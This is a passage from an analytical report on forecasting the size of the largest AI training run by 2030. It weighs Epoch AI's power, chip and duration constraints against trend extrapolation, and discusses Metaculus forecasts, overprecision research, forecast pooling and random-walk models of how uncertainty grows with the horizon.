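The last column of the table converts each interval to an interquartile ratio, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (80% interval, FLOP) | Interquartile ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 11 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 8 |
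| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 71 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade, with power as the tightest constraint and chips the next tightest. A run has to satisfy all four constraints, so the lowest one sets the overall limit, and the median of that limit is lower than the median of any single constraint. If the constraints were independent and each followed the bell curve assumed in the table, the chance that all four allowed a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be just under one in three. The positive correlations between the constraints raise that chance, but it can't exceed the roughly even chance that power alone would allow such a run.

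The word "likely" therefore depends on Epoch having been cautious about power, as it seems to have been. It assumed that nobody would build power stations for AI beyond those utilities and analysts already forecast. It also estimated that paying for new gas plants would add only about 40 percent to what developers spend on chips by 2030, though connecting plants to the grid can take years.

Epoch's figure is also only an estimate of what is possible. The study largely left out whether companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a cluster. A forecast of the largest training run has to consider both the physical limit and how much companies will spend, because the tighter of these two constraints determines the size of the run.

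### Why the trend gives a higher figure

The trend from Grok 4 gives 2.8 × 10^30 FLOP, 14 times Epoch's 2 × 10^29. Epoch's figure also came from the trend, as it stood in 2024, so physical limits do not explain the gap. Epoch started from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and applied six years of growth at 4.1-fold a year, which gives 1.8 × 10^29. It then found that these limits would probably allow a run of that size.

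Most of the gap comes from the starting point. If Epoch's six years end with 2030, its older trend was at 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and Grok 4 used about 6.5 times as much. Faster growth, 4.8 times a year instead of 4.1, adds another factor of 2.4 over five and a half years. Extending the trend from Grok 4 therefore assumes both that one unusually large run is typical and that growth from there will be faster than before. Astra's modest increase over Grok 4 suggests that part of Grok 4's lead over the older trend was temporary.

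Physical limits, however, make the higher figure less likely. If 2 × 10^29 FLOP takes 6 gigawatts, 2.8 × 10^30 would take 84 gigawatts, almost as much as Epoch projected for all US data centers in 2030. Four-bit arithmetic or faster progress in chips could reduce the power needed, but a forecaster who accepts the power estimates even roughly should put most of the probability for the end of 2030 below the extrapolated trend.

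### How long a run can last

Developers can't lengthen training runs indefinitely. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* explains that a very long run loses to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Suppose that waiting a year to start gives a developer *G* times as much progress from each day of training. For a fixed finishing date, the total progress from a run of *T* years is proportional to

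*T* × *G*^(−*T*),

which is highest when *T* = 1/ln *G*. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. *G* is then about 4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress makes the best length shorter. The uncertainty in these rates gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

If frontier training runs keep getting 1.4 times as long each year, they would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, extrapolating the trend from Grok 4 would give about 8 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030, less than a third of the original figure.

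Epoch's analysis of training durations uses a looser limit of one year. For 19 models with known training times, it calculates how much compute the same hardware could have delivered in a full year. That amount has grown 3.2-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.3 to 4.3), while actual training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year. If both trends continue, actual compute will reach the one-year maximum around March 2029 (90 percent interval February 2028 to November 2030). Growth would then fall to about 3.2-fold a year unless developers expanded their hardware faster, which would roughly halve the trend forecast for the end of 2030.

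The record-holding runs have not followed the trend toward longer training. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 and Grok 3 each trained for around 100 days, and OpenAI reportedly trained Astra for 90 to 120. Developers could still gain a factor of two or three in compute with runs longer than Astra's. But record runs have stayed about the same length for four years, which suggests that competition to release new models may keep developers from extending them much.

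### Chip supply and one company's share

If runs stop getting longer, growth depends on the computing power that one company can gather. Romeo Dean forecast this for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Of this, chips becoming more efficient contributed 1.35 and higher production 1.65. The leading company's share of the stock would also grow 1.5-fold a year, so its computing power would grow

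2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold a year.

If the record grew at the same rate from Grok 4, it would reach about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027, compared with 2.5 × 10^28 if it grew 4.8-fold a year. Even the lower figure assumes that training keeps its share of the company's chips. Dean expected companies to shift computing power toward research experiments and generating training data, leaving only about 20 percent for training runs by 2027. Dean also expected that after 2027 a wafer shortage would slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold.

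Dean's forecast of total supply has been fairly accurate so far. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. The leading company grew faster than he expected. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million.

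One company can't outgrow the whole industry forever. In an example from Epoch, two companies that together have 20 percent of the world's computing power quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

Epoch estimated that a single run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity, and its study of physical limits assumed that one company could devote at most about a quarter of the total to a run. The faster total capacity grows, the longer runs can keep growing 4.8-fold a year before they reach that limit.

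Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023. Growth at that rate would leave room for about six years, but growth has slowed. Epoch estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. According to its *AI chips*, total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total will settle at the same rate, and the room will run out in about three and a half years.

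*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also starts from the world's total AI compute, to forecast how many models will exceed regulatory thresholds. It projects that total, assigns part of it to training, and divides that part among models of different sizes. Its 90 percent intervals are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

Two of their inputs show how much such a model can depend on judgement. For the growth of total compute, they averaged Dean's figure of 3.4-fold a year with a historical rate of 6.3-fold, giving Dean's figure three times the weight. This produced a rate of about 4.1-fold, and they acknowledged that the weighting was subjective. They also needed the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest model. The historical shares ran from about 10 to 50 percent, and they extended the range down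 to 5 percent. The historical range rests on six data points, one for each year from 2017 to 2023 except 2018, which was excluded as an outlier.

A forecast of the largest training run depends heavily on the share of training compute that goes to that run. If every value from 5 to 50 percent is equally likely, the quartiles are 16 and 39 percent, so the share alone has an interquartile ratio of 2.4. A count of models above a compute threshold is less sensitive to the share, because a fixed amount of training compute can go to one very large model or to several somewhat smaller ones that still exceed the threshold.

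### What companies were building in 2026

Plans for individual sites can be used to check forecasts for the next year or two, since companies have to start building long before a run begins. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. The largest site on Epoch's list for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Growth between those dates would be only about 2.2-fold a year, although companies may still announce or enlarge other sites.

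At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, 1.1 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 10^28 in 8.6 months. Hyperion could reach about 3 × 10^28 in 8.6 months. Using 8-bit arithmetic or several sites at once would raise these figures.

Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, amounted to roughly a seventh of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 and about 1 percent of all AI chips sold by then. OpenAI could have trained a much larger model by taking chips from research and from serving its users, so a lack of hardware did not keep the record near 10^27 in 2026. For short horizons, the most uncertain factor may be how a company divides its chips, which neither the trend nor the supply forecasts measure directly.

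Spending was still rising fast enough to support the trend. Epoch reports that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter and that its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. With performance per dollar improving about 1.35-fold a year, these budgets would buy four to five times as much computing power each year.

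Those rates are much harder for the industry as a whole to sustain. Epoch expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading companies have most of the available chips, fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030.

Construction also takes longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the time between deciding to invest and having the chips in use. Growth in training runs could slow later, because companies can devote a larger fraction of their existing chips to training runs. Epoch thinks this could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years.

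## Asking forecasters for percentiles and combining their answers

Trend lines and component models leave some inputs to judgement, such as how much companies will spend in 2030 and whether growth will slow before then. Another approach is to ask many people to forecast the size of the largest training run directly, then combine their answers. The result depends on what the forecasters know and on how the organizers ask the question and combine the answers.

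### A workshop on the compute trend

In 2019, a group of forecasters met online to discuss whether the growth in OpenAI's 2018 chart would last. They worked on three questions from Metaculus's AI section. Each was about whether, by 2024, the compute record would go two years without growing by a given factor (two, eight or 32). At the rate OpenAI had measured, the record would grow more than 100-fold in two years, so even growth just short of 32-fold would be a marked slowdown.

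The organizers planned a little over an hour of work:

1. Three minutes alone to list ambiguities in the questions, then five to discuss them.
2. Two minutes alone to write down a first estimate, then three to compare estimates.
3. Thirty minutes of writing in a shared document, under headings such as outside views, factorizations, uncertainties and scenarios.
4. Fifteen minutes to discuss the points with the most votes.
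5. Five minutes to revise the estimates and share them.

Because participants wrote their first estimates alone, those numbers reflected each person's own information before the group could influence them.

For an outside view, the participants looked at five two-year windows between 2012 and 2018. The record at least doubled in four of them, grew at least tenfold in three, and grew 32-fold in one or two. This put the chance of no doubling in a single window at 20 percent. But one participant pointed out that the questions were about the chance that a five-year period contains at least one slow window. If five years amount to 2.5 independent windows, the chance of at least one without a doubling is 1 − 0.8^2.5, or 43 percent.

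| | No doubling | Less than 8-fold | Less than 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past windows | 20% | 40% (less than 10-fold) | 60–80% |
| Chance of at least one in five years | 43% | 72% | 90–98% |
| Most first estimates | 10–30% | 40–60% | 60–90% |
| Recorded final estimates | 14%, 20%, 25% | 40%, 60% | 80%, 90% |

One participant instead gave ranges of 30 to 65 percent, 60 to 85 percent and 70 to 92 percent, as prices for buying and selling a bet. The other estimates are closer to the rates for a single window than to the rates for five years. Neither set of rates is precise, because there are only five past windows and they overlap, but the difference between the two sets is large enough to matter.

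The record did then go two years without doubling, since GPT-3 used less than twice as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. The participants thought that AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, had used 10,000 to 25,000 petaFLOP/s-days in January 2019, far more than GPT-3 later did. If they were right, the record did not grow over the following two years. Either way, the slow period had already begun or was just beginning when they met.

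Their list of factors resembles later component models. It included chip prices, willingness to spend, the time needed to assemble a large cluster, and changes in numerical precision that could raise the operation count. One participant assumed that performance per dollar and spending would each double every year, so compute would grow fourfold a year and 16-fold in two years. This participant initially put the probability of two-year growth below eightfold at 40 percent and below 32-fold at 60 percent. Sevilla and colleagues later found growth of about fourfold a year.

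The shared document also quoted a Metaculus user's calculation, made 15 months ahead, of the record in July 2020. OpenAI's chart had about 15 notable projects in seven years, which implies 2.7 in 15 months. If their dates are random and each is larger than the last, the final project in that period should come after about 10.9 months, enough time for compute to double just over three times. Starting from an estimate of 28,000 petaFLOP/s-days for AlphaStar, the user expected a record above 200,000. GPT-3 used less than a fiftieth of that. The user had estimated the timing carefully, but the starting value and growth rate were both too high.

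### The question opened in 2021

In January 2021, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the size of the record training run itself. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, had commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The resulting tournament offered prize money and included the first two dates of the compute question.

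Metaculus treats each date as a separate question, and forecasters can choose which ones to answer. By January 2025, Metaculus listed 77 forecasters for the whole group of questions, but only 43 had given a forecast for the first date. The table shows the pooled forecasts in petaFLOP/s-days, with FLOP in brackets.

| Date of the record | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Interquartile ratio |
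|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 7,718 (6.7 × 10^23) | 16,980 (1.5 × 10^24) | 37,330 (3.2 × 10^24) | 4.8 |
| February 2023 | 26,933 (2.3 × 10^24) | 57,278 (4.9 × 10^24) | 116,672 (1.0 × 10^25) | 4.3 |
| Nearer open date | 976,000 (8.4 × 10^25) | 6.07 million (5.2 × 10^26) | 44.4 million (3.8 × 10^27) | 45 |
| Later open date | 7.02 million (6.1 × 10^26) | 71.9 million (6.2 × 10^27) | about 1 billion (8.6 × 10^28) | 142 |

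The last two rows show forecasts made in January 2025, when Metaculus had not yet resolved the question for either date. The nearer date's ratio of 45 equals about 2.4 years of growth at a rate of fivefold a year.

The February 2023 row shows the Metaculus Prediction, which takes forecasters' track records into account, as it stood when forecasting closed. The other rows show the Community Prediction, which Metaculus bases on the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The pooling method affects the width of the range as well as its center. For January 2022, the Metaculus Prediction had quartiles of 8,407 and 31,621, a ratio of 3.8, compared with 4.8 for the Community Prediction.

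### From three numbers to a full distribution

Metaculus asks each user for a full probability curve, which can be a weighted mix of several curves. A forecaster could use one for continued growth and another for a slowdown. The site then pools all the users' curves and reads the quartiles off the result. If a survey collects only percentiles, the analyst has to draw a curve through them.

The simplest choice is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its quartiles always lie 0.6745 standard deviations on either side of the median, so

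standard deviation = (log10 of the 75th percentile − log10 of the 25th) ÷ 1.349.

For the nearer open date, this gives a standard deviation of 1.23 orders of magnitude. The curve then gives the probability that the record will exceed any given size. A run of 10^27 FLOP is 0.28 orders of magnitude above the median, or 0.23 standard deviations, so the chance of a larger record is 41 percent.

For the later date, the upper quartile is 1.14 orders of magnitude above the median and the lower quartile is 1.01 below it, so no single bell curve fits all three points. An analyst can instead join halves of two different bell curves at the median, with a standard deviation of 1.50 orders of magnitude below it and 1.70 above it.

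Three percentiles barely constrain the tails. With the half-curves, the 95th percentile for the later date is about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. A Student's t curve with three degrees of freedom, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, can have the same median and upper quartile, yet its 95th percentile is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, five times as high.

A bell curve fitted to a forecast's quartiles can badly understate the chance of an extreme outcome. For the January 2022 forecast, it gives about a 0.02 percent chance that the record would exceed a million petaFLOP/s-days, while the forecasters themselves gave 0.8 percent. Pooled forecasts often have heavy tails because a few forecasters expect something quite different from the rest. Asking for more percentiles helps, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked for five in 2022.

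### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Psychologists have studied this kind of question for decades, mostly by asking about facts that participants don't know exactly. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) describes how Alpert and Raiffa asked people to state a lower and an upper quartile directly.

Ranges of this kind contain the right answer too rarely. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this overprecision and report that people's 90 percent intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, separated two causes. One is that people vary in how wide they make their intervals. Suppose someone makes half of their 90 percent intervals half as wide as they should be, and the other half one and a half times as wide. The average width is right, but if errors follow a bell curve, the intervals contain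 only 79 percent of the answers, because narrowing an interval loses far more answers than widening it by the same amount gains.

The main cause was that the intervals were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be. If a forecaster's quartiles were that close together on a logarithmic scale, the outcome would land between them about 21 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. That forecaster would have to raise an interquartile ratio of 4.8 to about 50 to correct it.

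That result is among the worst found, and widening every compute forecast by the same factor would be a mistake. The participants individually answered questions such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. Forecasters on Metaculus can look things up and learn from their scores, and pooling their forecasts often widens the final range. Still, a single expert's quartiles for a record several years away are suspect if they are only a factor of three or four apart.

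Overconfidence also depends on the form of the question. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that it almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given interval contained the answer, instead of producing the interval themselves. In a related paper, Winman and coauthors suggest that people treat the small sample of cases they remember as if it represented all cases. On average, the share of a small sample that lies above a given value matches the share of all cases, but a small sample usually misses the extremes, so its spread is too small.

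Haran developed a method that uses this difference. Forecasters assign a probability to each of a set of intervals that together cover the entire range of possible values. This reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. The method also makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise have left out. For compute, a forecaster might assign probabilities to 10^26–10^27 FLOP, 10^27–10^28 FLOP and so on, and the analyst would add them up to find the quartiles.

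Widening everyone's ranges by a fixed factor is less promising. Jon Baron, a psychologist quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks no mathematical correction will work consistently, because the problem is psychological. He thinks changing how people approach the task might help a lot.

### Combining two forecasts

Suppose one forecaster has a median of 10^26 FLOP and another a median of 10^28, and each has quartiles one order of magnitude apart. We can combine their forecasts by averaging each percentile on the logarithmic scale, or by averaging the probabilities they give to each size of run. The results below assume bell curves.

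| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Interquartile ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10^25.5 | 10^26 | 10^26.5 | 10 |
| Second forecaster | 10^27.5 | 10^28 | 10^28.5 | 10 |
| Average of percentiles | 10^26.5 | 10^27 | 10^27.5 | 10 |
| Average of probabilities | 10^26.0 | 10^27 | 10^28.0 | about 100 |

Averaging percentiles gives a new forecast as confident as each of the originals, centered on a value that both forecasters thought unlikely. It puts a 50 percent chance on the range from 10^26.5 to 10^27.5, while each forecaster gave that range only 23 percent. Averaging probabilities keeps the 23 percent and turns the disagreement into uncertainty. In terms of variance,

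variance of averaged probabilities = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Averaging the percentiles of these two forecasts leaves out the last term. It also matters that the average is taken over logarithms, because the ordinary average of 10^26 and 10^28 is about 5 × 10^27, which depends almost entirely on the higher forecast.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that averaging probabilities and averaging percentiles always give the same mean, but averaging percentiles always gives a lower variance. They argued that the narrower forecast can be better, and tested both methods on professional forecasts of growth and inflation. Taylor and Meng likewise describe the extra spread from averaging probabilities as a significant problem. Forecasters can reduce it by removing some of the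 distributions before averaging.

*Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) found that, in data from 49 studies that used expert judgement, averaging percentiles produced the most informative forecasts but reduced their statistical accuracy. A test at the 5 percent level rejected the hypothesis that the averaged percentiles were accurate in 28 of the studies. If they had been accurate in every study, two or three rejections would be expected by chance.

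Whether it is better to average probabilities or percentiles depends on why the forecasters disagree and how wide their own ranges are. If each forecaster is well calibrated and they disagree because each has only part of the evidence, averaging probabilities produces a range that is too wide. If their own ranges are too narrow, the extra width corrects some of the error. Forecasters often disagree about whether the trend in the largest training run will break, and averaging percentiles may then produce a forecast halfway between the two outcomes that matches neither. This problem and the evidence on overprecision favor averaging probabilities for horizons of several years, although a group with good records on short-term questions could reasonably average percentiles instead.

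Forecasts can also be pooled by taking their median at every point. If a third forecaster joins and agrees with the first, the median is their shared forecast, with a ratio of 10 between its quartiles, and the forecaster at 10^28 no longer affects the result. Averaging the three probabilities would give quartiles of about 10^25.8 and 10^27.6, a ratio of about 65. A median protects the pool from careless or extreme forecasts, but it can also discard the forecasts of a minority who have noticed something important.

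### Old forecasts and small pools

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. The Community Prediction gives newer forecasts more weight, but this helps only if people keep submitting them. For the later open date, Metaculus showed the same lower quartile and median, to three digits, in October 2024 and January 2025, and the upper quartile barely moved. Some forecasters may have looked again and seen no reason to change, but if many had been updating their forecasts, the lower quartile and median would probably have moved a little.

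The width of an old forecast can be as out of date as its median. Someone forecasting a record five years ahead may have chosen an interquartile ratio of 100, while a new forecast with only a year remaining might have a ratio of 5. If both have the same median, averaging their probabilities gives a ratio of about 13, which is more uncertainty than the remaining year justifies. Forecasters could no longer update after the question closed in March 2025, so the pooled ranges don't reflect Grok 4 or anything later.

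A single person can move a small pool's combined forecast a long way. Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* (2023) is about the largest training run before a year of explosive growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. The quartiles were 6.9 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP with seven forecasters, and 4.1 × 10^28 and 1.1 × 10^39 with eight in June 2026. The ratio of the upper quartile to the lower had grown from about 2,300 to almost 30 billion. A month later, a ninth person had joined and the median had dropped from 5.5 × 10^30 to 1.9 × 10^30 FLOP. Earlier members may have changed their forecasts too, but with so few people the quartiles mostly reflect who happened to take part.

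### How a question's limits distort the answer

The writer of a numerical question on Metaculus has to choose a lowest and a highest value. If a bound is open, forecasters can put probability beyond it but can't specify how far beyond. *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, by will_aldred and Lawrence, set an upper bound of $1 billion for a question about cost. The forecasts of 25 people in late 2024 show the effect of this bound.

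| Year | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $219 million | $368 million | $544 million | 2.5 |
| 2026 | $617 million | $873 million | $1 billion | 1.6 |
| 2030 | $889 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1.1 |

In the table, "$1 billion" means $1 billion or more, so the true ratio for the later years can't be calculated. The listed figures therefore make the forecasters look more certain about 2030 than about 2024. Metaculus showed nearly the same pattern at another date, with a 2030 lower quartile of $928 million.

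The bound probably affected the lower quartile as well. The cost would about double from $178 million in 2023 to the 2024 median, and at that rate it would reach roughly $29 billion in 2030. A forecaster who expected that growth to continue would have had to put nearly all the probability outside the visible range. The 2030 lower quartile of $889 million suggests that many forecasters instead put much of their probability just below the limit.

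An upper bound can also hide the tail of a forecast without changing the quartiles. For one date in Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)*, the median was 2 × 10^25 and the quartiles were 1.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25. The upper bound was 10^26, and forecasters gave a larger run an 8.5 percent chance. A bell curve fitted to the quartiles on a log scale would give it about half a percent. Many forecasters evidently took a much larger run seriously, but the question could not record whether they had in mind 2 × 10^26 or 10^28.

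Very wide limits avoid this problem but reduce precision. The question about gross world product runs from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP, and at one point its forecasters put only 3 percent of their probability below the range and 0.2 percent above it. But Metaculus caps the peak of a forecast curve at about 35 times the height of a flat distribution over the range. Across 25 orders of magnitude, the sharpest bell curve allowed has an interquartile ratio of about 2.4. That hardly matters for a long-range question, but on a question about next month's record it would force well-informed forecasters to appear more uncertain than they are.

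### Thresholds instead of percentiles

In a percentile question, forecasters estimate the size of the run at a given probability. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a 10^27 FLOP model is instead a threshold question, in which forecasters estimate the probability that a run will reach a given size. They give one probability that a US organization will reach the threshold by the deadline and another for organizations elsewhere. Both could succeed, so the two probabilities need not add up to 100 percent. If a forecaster answers 60 and 20 percent, the chance that anyone reaches the threshold is between 60 and 80 percent, depending on how likely it is that both do.

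A full distribution gives the probability of exceeding any threshold. The curves fitted to the January 2025 Metaculus forecasts give a 41 percent chance of a record above 10^27 FLOP by the nearer open date and 70 percent by the later one. But many distributions fit any single threshold probability. A 41 percent chance is consistent with a median of 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP and an interquartile ratio of 45, but also with a median of 9 × 10^26 FLOP and a ratio of 1.9.

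Asking about several thresholds can supply the missing information. One participant in the 2019 workshop gave final probabilities of 25, 60 and 90 percent that the slowest two-year growth would be less than twofold, eightfold and 32-fold, respectively, so the lower quartile is a factor of two. Drawing straight lines between the three points on a logarithmic scale puts the median at about 5.4 and the upper quartile at 16. The research on overprecision suggests that quartiles obtained this way may be better calibrated than ones people state directly. However, the organizer's thresholds can influence the answers, because forecasters may assume that they cover the plausible range.

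Threshold questions also go out of date. Once the record is far above the threshold, answers to the question no longer help predict future growth, so the organizer has to write a new question with a higher threshold.

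## Why the range widens with the horizon

Metaculus forecasters gave an interquartile ratio of 4.8 for the record in January 2022 and about 142 for the last date on the same question. Forecasters' habits and the pooling method explain part of the difference, but a range has to widen with the horizon even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. A simple model of growth shows how much it has to widen.

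### Shocks that accumulate

Let *y* be the base-10 logarithm of the record. Suppose it rises each year by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock, and that the shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

next year's *y* = this year's *y* + μ + shock.

This is a random walk with drift. After *h* years, *y* has risen by *h*μ plus the sum of *h* shocks. A forecaster who knows μ can predict everything except the shocks, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so

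variance of the forecast error = σ²*h*.

The standard deviation is therefore σ√*h*. On a logarithmic scale, the range for four years ahead is twice as wide as the range for one year ahead, rather than four times as wide, because years of faster and slower growth partly cancel out.

If σ is 0.35 orders of magnitude, for example, a typical shock multiplies or divides the record by 2.2. If the shocks also follow a bell curve, the base-10 logarithm of the interquartile ratio is 1.349 × σ√*h*, so the ratio is 3.0 after one year and 8.8 after four.

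In a random walk every shock is permanent, so a jump like Grok 4's raises the forecast for all later years by the same factor. With a straight line fitted to past runs, a run far above the line has no effect on the forecast for later years. The scatter therefore doesn't accumulate, which is why extending the trend from Grok 4 gave a ratio of only about 3.5 for the end of 2030, five and a half years ahead.

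Training compute probably falls between the two. A company that builds a bigger cluster keeps it, but it can also train one unusually large model and then return to smaller ones.

### An uncertain growth rate

In practice nobody knows μ. Suppose the forecaster estimates it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The average of *m* independent changes has variance σ²/*m*. The forecast then adds the same mistaken growth rate *h* times, which multiplies the error by *h* and its variance by *h*². This error comes from past shocks and the accumulated error from future ones, so the two are independent and their variances add:

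variance = σ²*h* + σ²*h*²/*m* = σ²(*h* + *h*²/*m*).

The two terms are equal when *h* = *m*. When *h* is larger than *m*, the second term dominates, and the range, measured on a logarithmic scale, widens almost in proportion to *h*. The table uses σ = 0.35 and *m* = 10.

| Horizon | Interquartile ratio, growth rate known | Interquartile ratio, growth rate estimated | Share of variance from the growth rate |
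|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0 | 3.1 | 9% |
| 2 years | 4.7 | 5.4 | 17% |
| 5 years | 11 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 years | 31 | 130 | 50% |
| 25 years | 230 | 26,000 | 71% |

The average of the yearly changes is the last value of *y* minus the first, divided by *m*, because the values in between cancel. The growth rate of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to Astra therefore depends on only two runs. If the record is a random walk, the runs in between would not improve the estimate. Only a longer history would, but it would include years when growth may have had different causes.

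Epoch AI's estimate that the largest data center grows 3.3-fold a year is a real example of the same problem. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch randomly varied the sites' sizes and opening dates within their margins of error and refitted the trend 1,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles for the yearly growth factor were 2.3 and 5.1. Forecasts based on those two rates differ by a factor of 2.2 after one year and 54 after five.

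### A test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the formula on historical costs. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they estimated the growth rate and the size of the shocks from the five yearly changes before a given past year, then forecast the cost up to 20 years after that year. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

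Milk prices are far steadier than the cost of DNA sequencing, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own estimated volatility before pooling them. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as *h* + *h*²/*m* predicts, and they shrank as predicted when the forecasts used longer histories, up to 16 years. But the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, and Farmer and Lafond had to assume that shocks persist to explain the excess.

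The formula also performed reasonably well in a second test. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) forecast the costs of 51 products and technologies from cumulative production rather than from time. When production grows at a steady rate, the variance formula is the same. So a forecaster who predicts training compute from spending can't expect a narrower range if spending has also grown steadily. The range will be wider, because Lafond and colleagues treated future production as known, while future spending is unknown.

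These tests are good evidence for how the range widens, but they apply to the record run only with caution, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies using each one's full history, so they left out nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which trends to leave out. Second, they studied unit costs, while training compute is a quantity. Their exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth.

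### How large the shocks are

Farmer and Lafond's data also give some idea of σ. After dividing their figures by 2.3 to convert from natural logarithms to orders of magnitude, σ is 0.36 for DNA sequencing, the noisiest technology in the set, 0.17 for computer memory chips and 0.07 for solar panels. Assuming a σ of 0.35 for training compute therefore treats it as about as noisy as DNA sequencing.

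That is plausible because the fastest-improving technologies were also the noisiest. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relationship in two ways, which give a σ of 0.30 and 0.53 at growth of 4.8-fold a year. Both fits extrapolate well beyond the data, since even DNA sequencing costs fell only 2.3-fold a year.

The estimate of σ depends on the starting year, and that choice affects the range more than anything in the derivation. The jumps between the main record runs since GPT-3 imply a σ of about 0.23. Starting from AlexNet raises it to 0.62, because very fast growth up to AlphaGo Zero was followed by almost none. With *m* still at 10, the five-year ratio would be 7 starting from GPT-3 and 195 starting from AlexNet.

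A forecaster who estimates σ from the same ten changes should also allow for error in that estimate, by using a Student's t curve with nine degrees of freedom instead of the bell curve. The effect on the quartiles is small at first but grows with the horizon. The five-year ratio rises from 20 to 22, and the 25-year ratio from 26,000 to 40,000.

### Persistent shocks and changing growth rates

An investment boom can raise growth for more than a year. In the version of the model that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, 63 percent of each year's shock carried over into the next year. If yearly growth in training compute varied as much as before but had this persistence, the interquartile ratio would be 48 after five years and about 850,000 after 25.

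The figure of 63 percent may be too high. Farmer and Lafond's estimates of persistence from the individual technologies averaged about 25 percent, although that was too low to explain the forecast errors. Yearly averages of a cost can also look persistent when the underlying process isn't. Over short periods, a jump in the size of the record run could even be followed by a pause instead of more fast growth, because a company that trains a very large model early may bring forward growth that would have come later.

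The growth rate itself can also drift. Suppose that it changes at random every year by a typical 0.05 orders of magnitude, which could turn growth of 4.8-fold a year into 4.3-fold or 5.4-fold. A change in the first year affects all *h* years of growth, a change in the second affects *h* − 1, and so on. This adds

0.05² × (1² + 2² + ... + *h*²)

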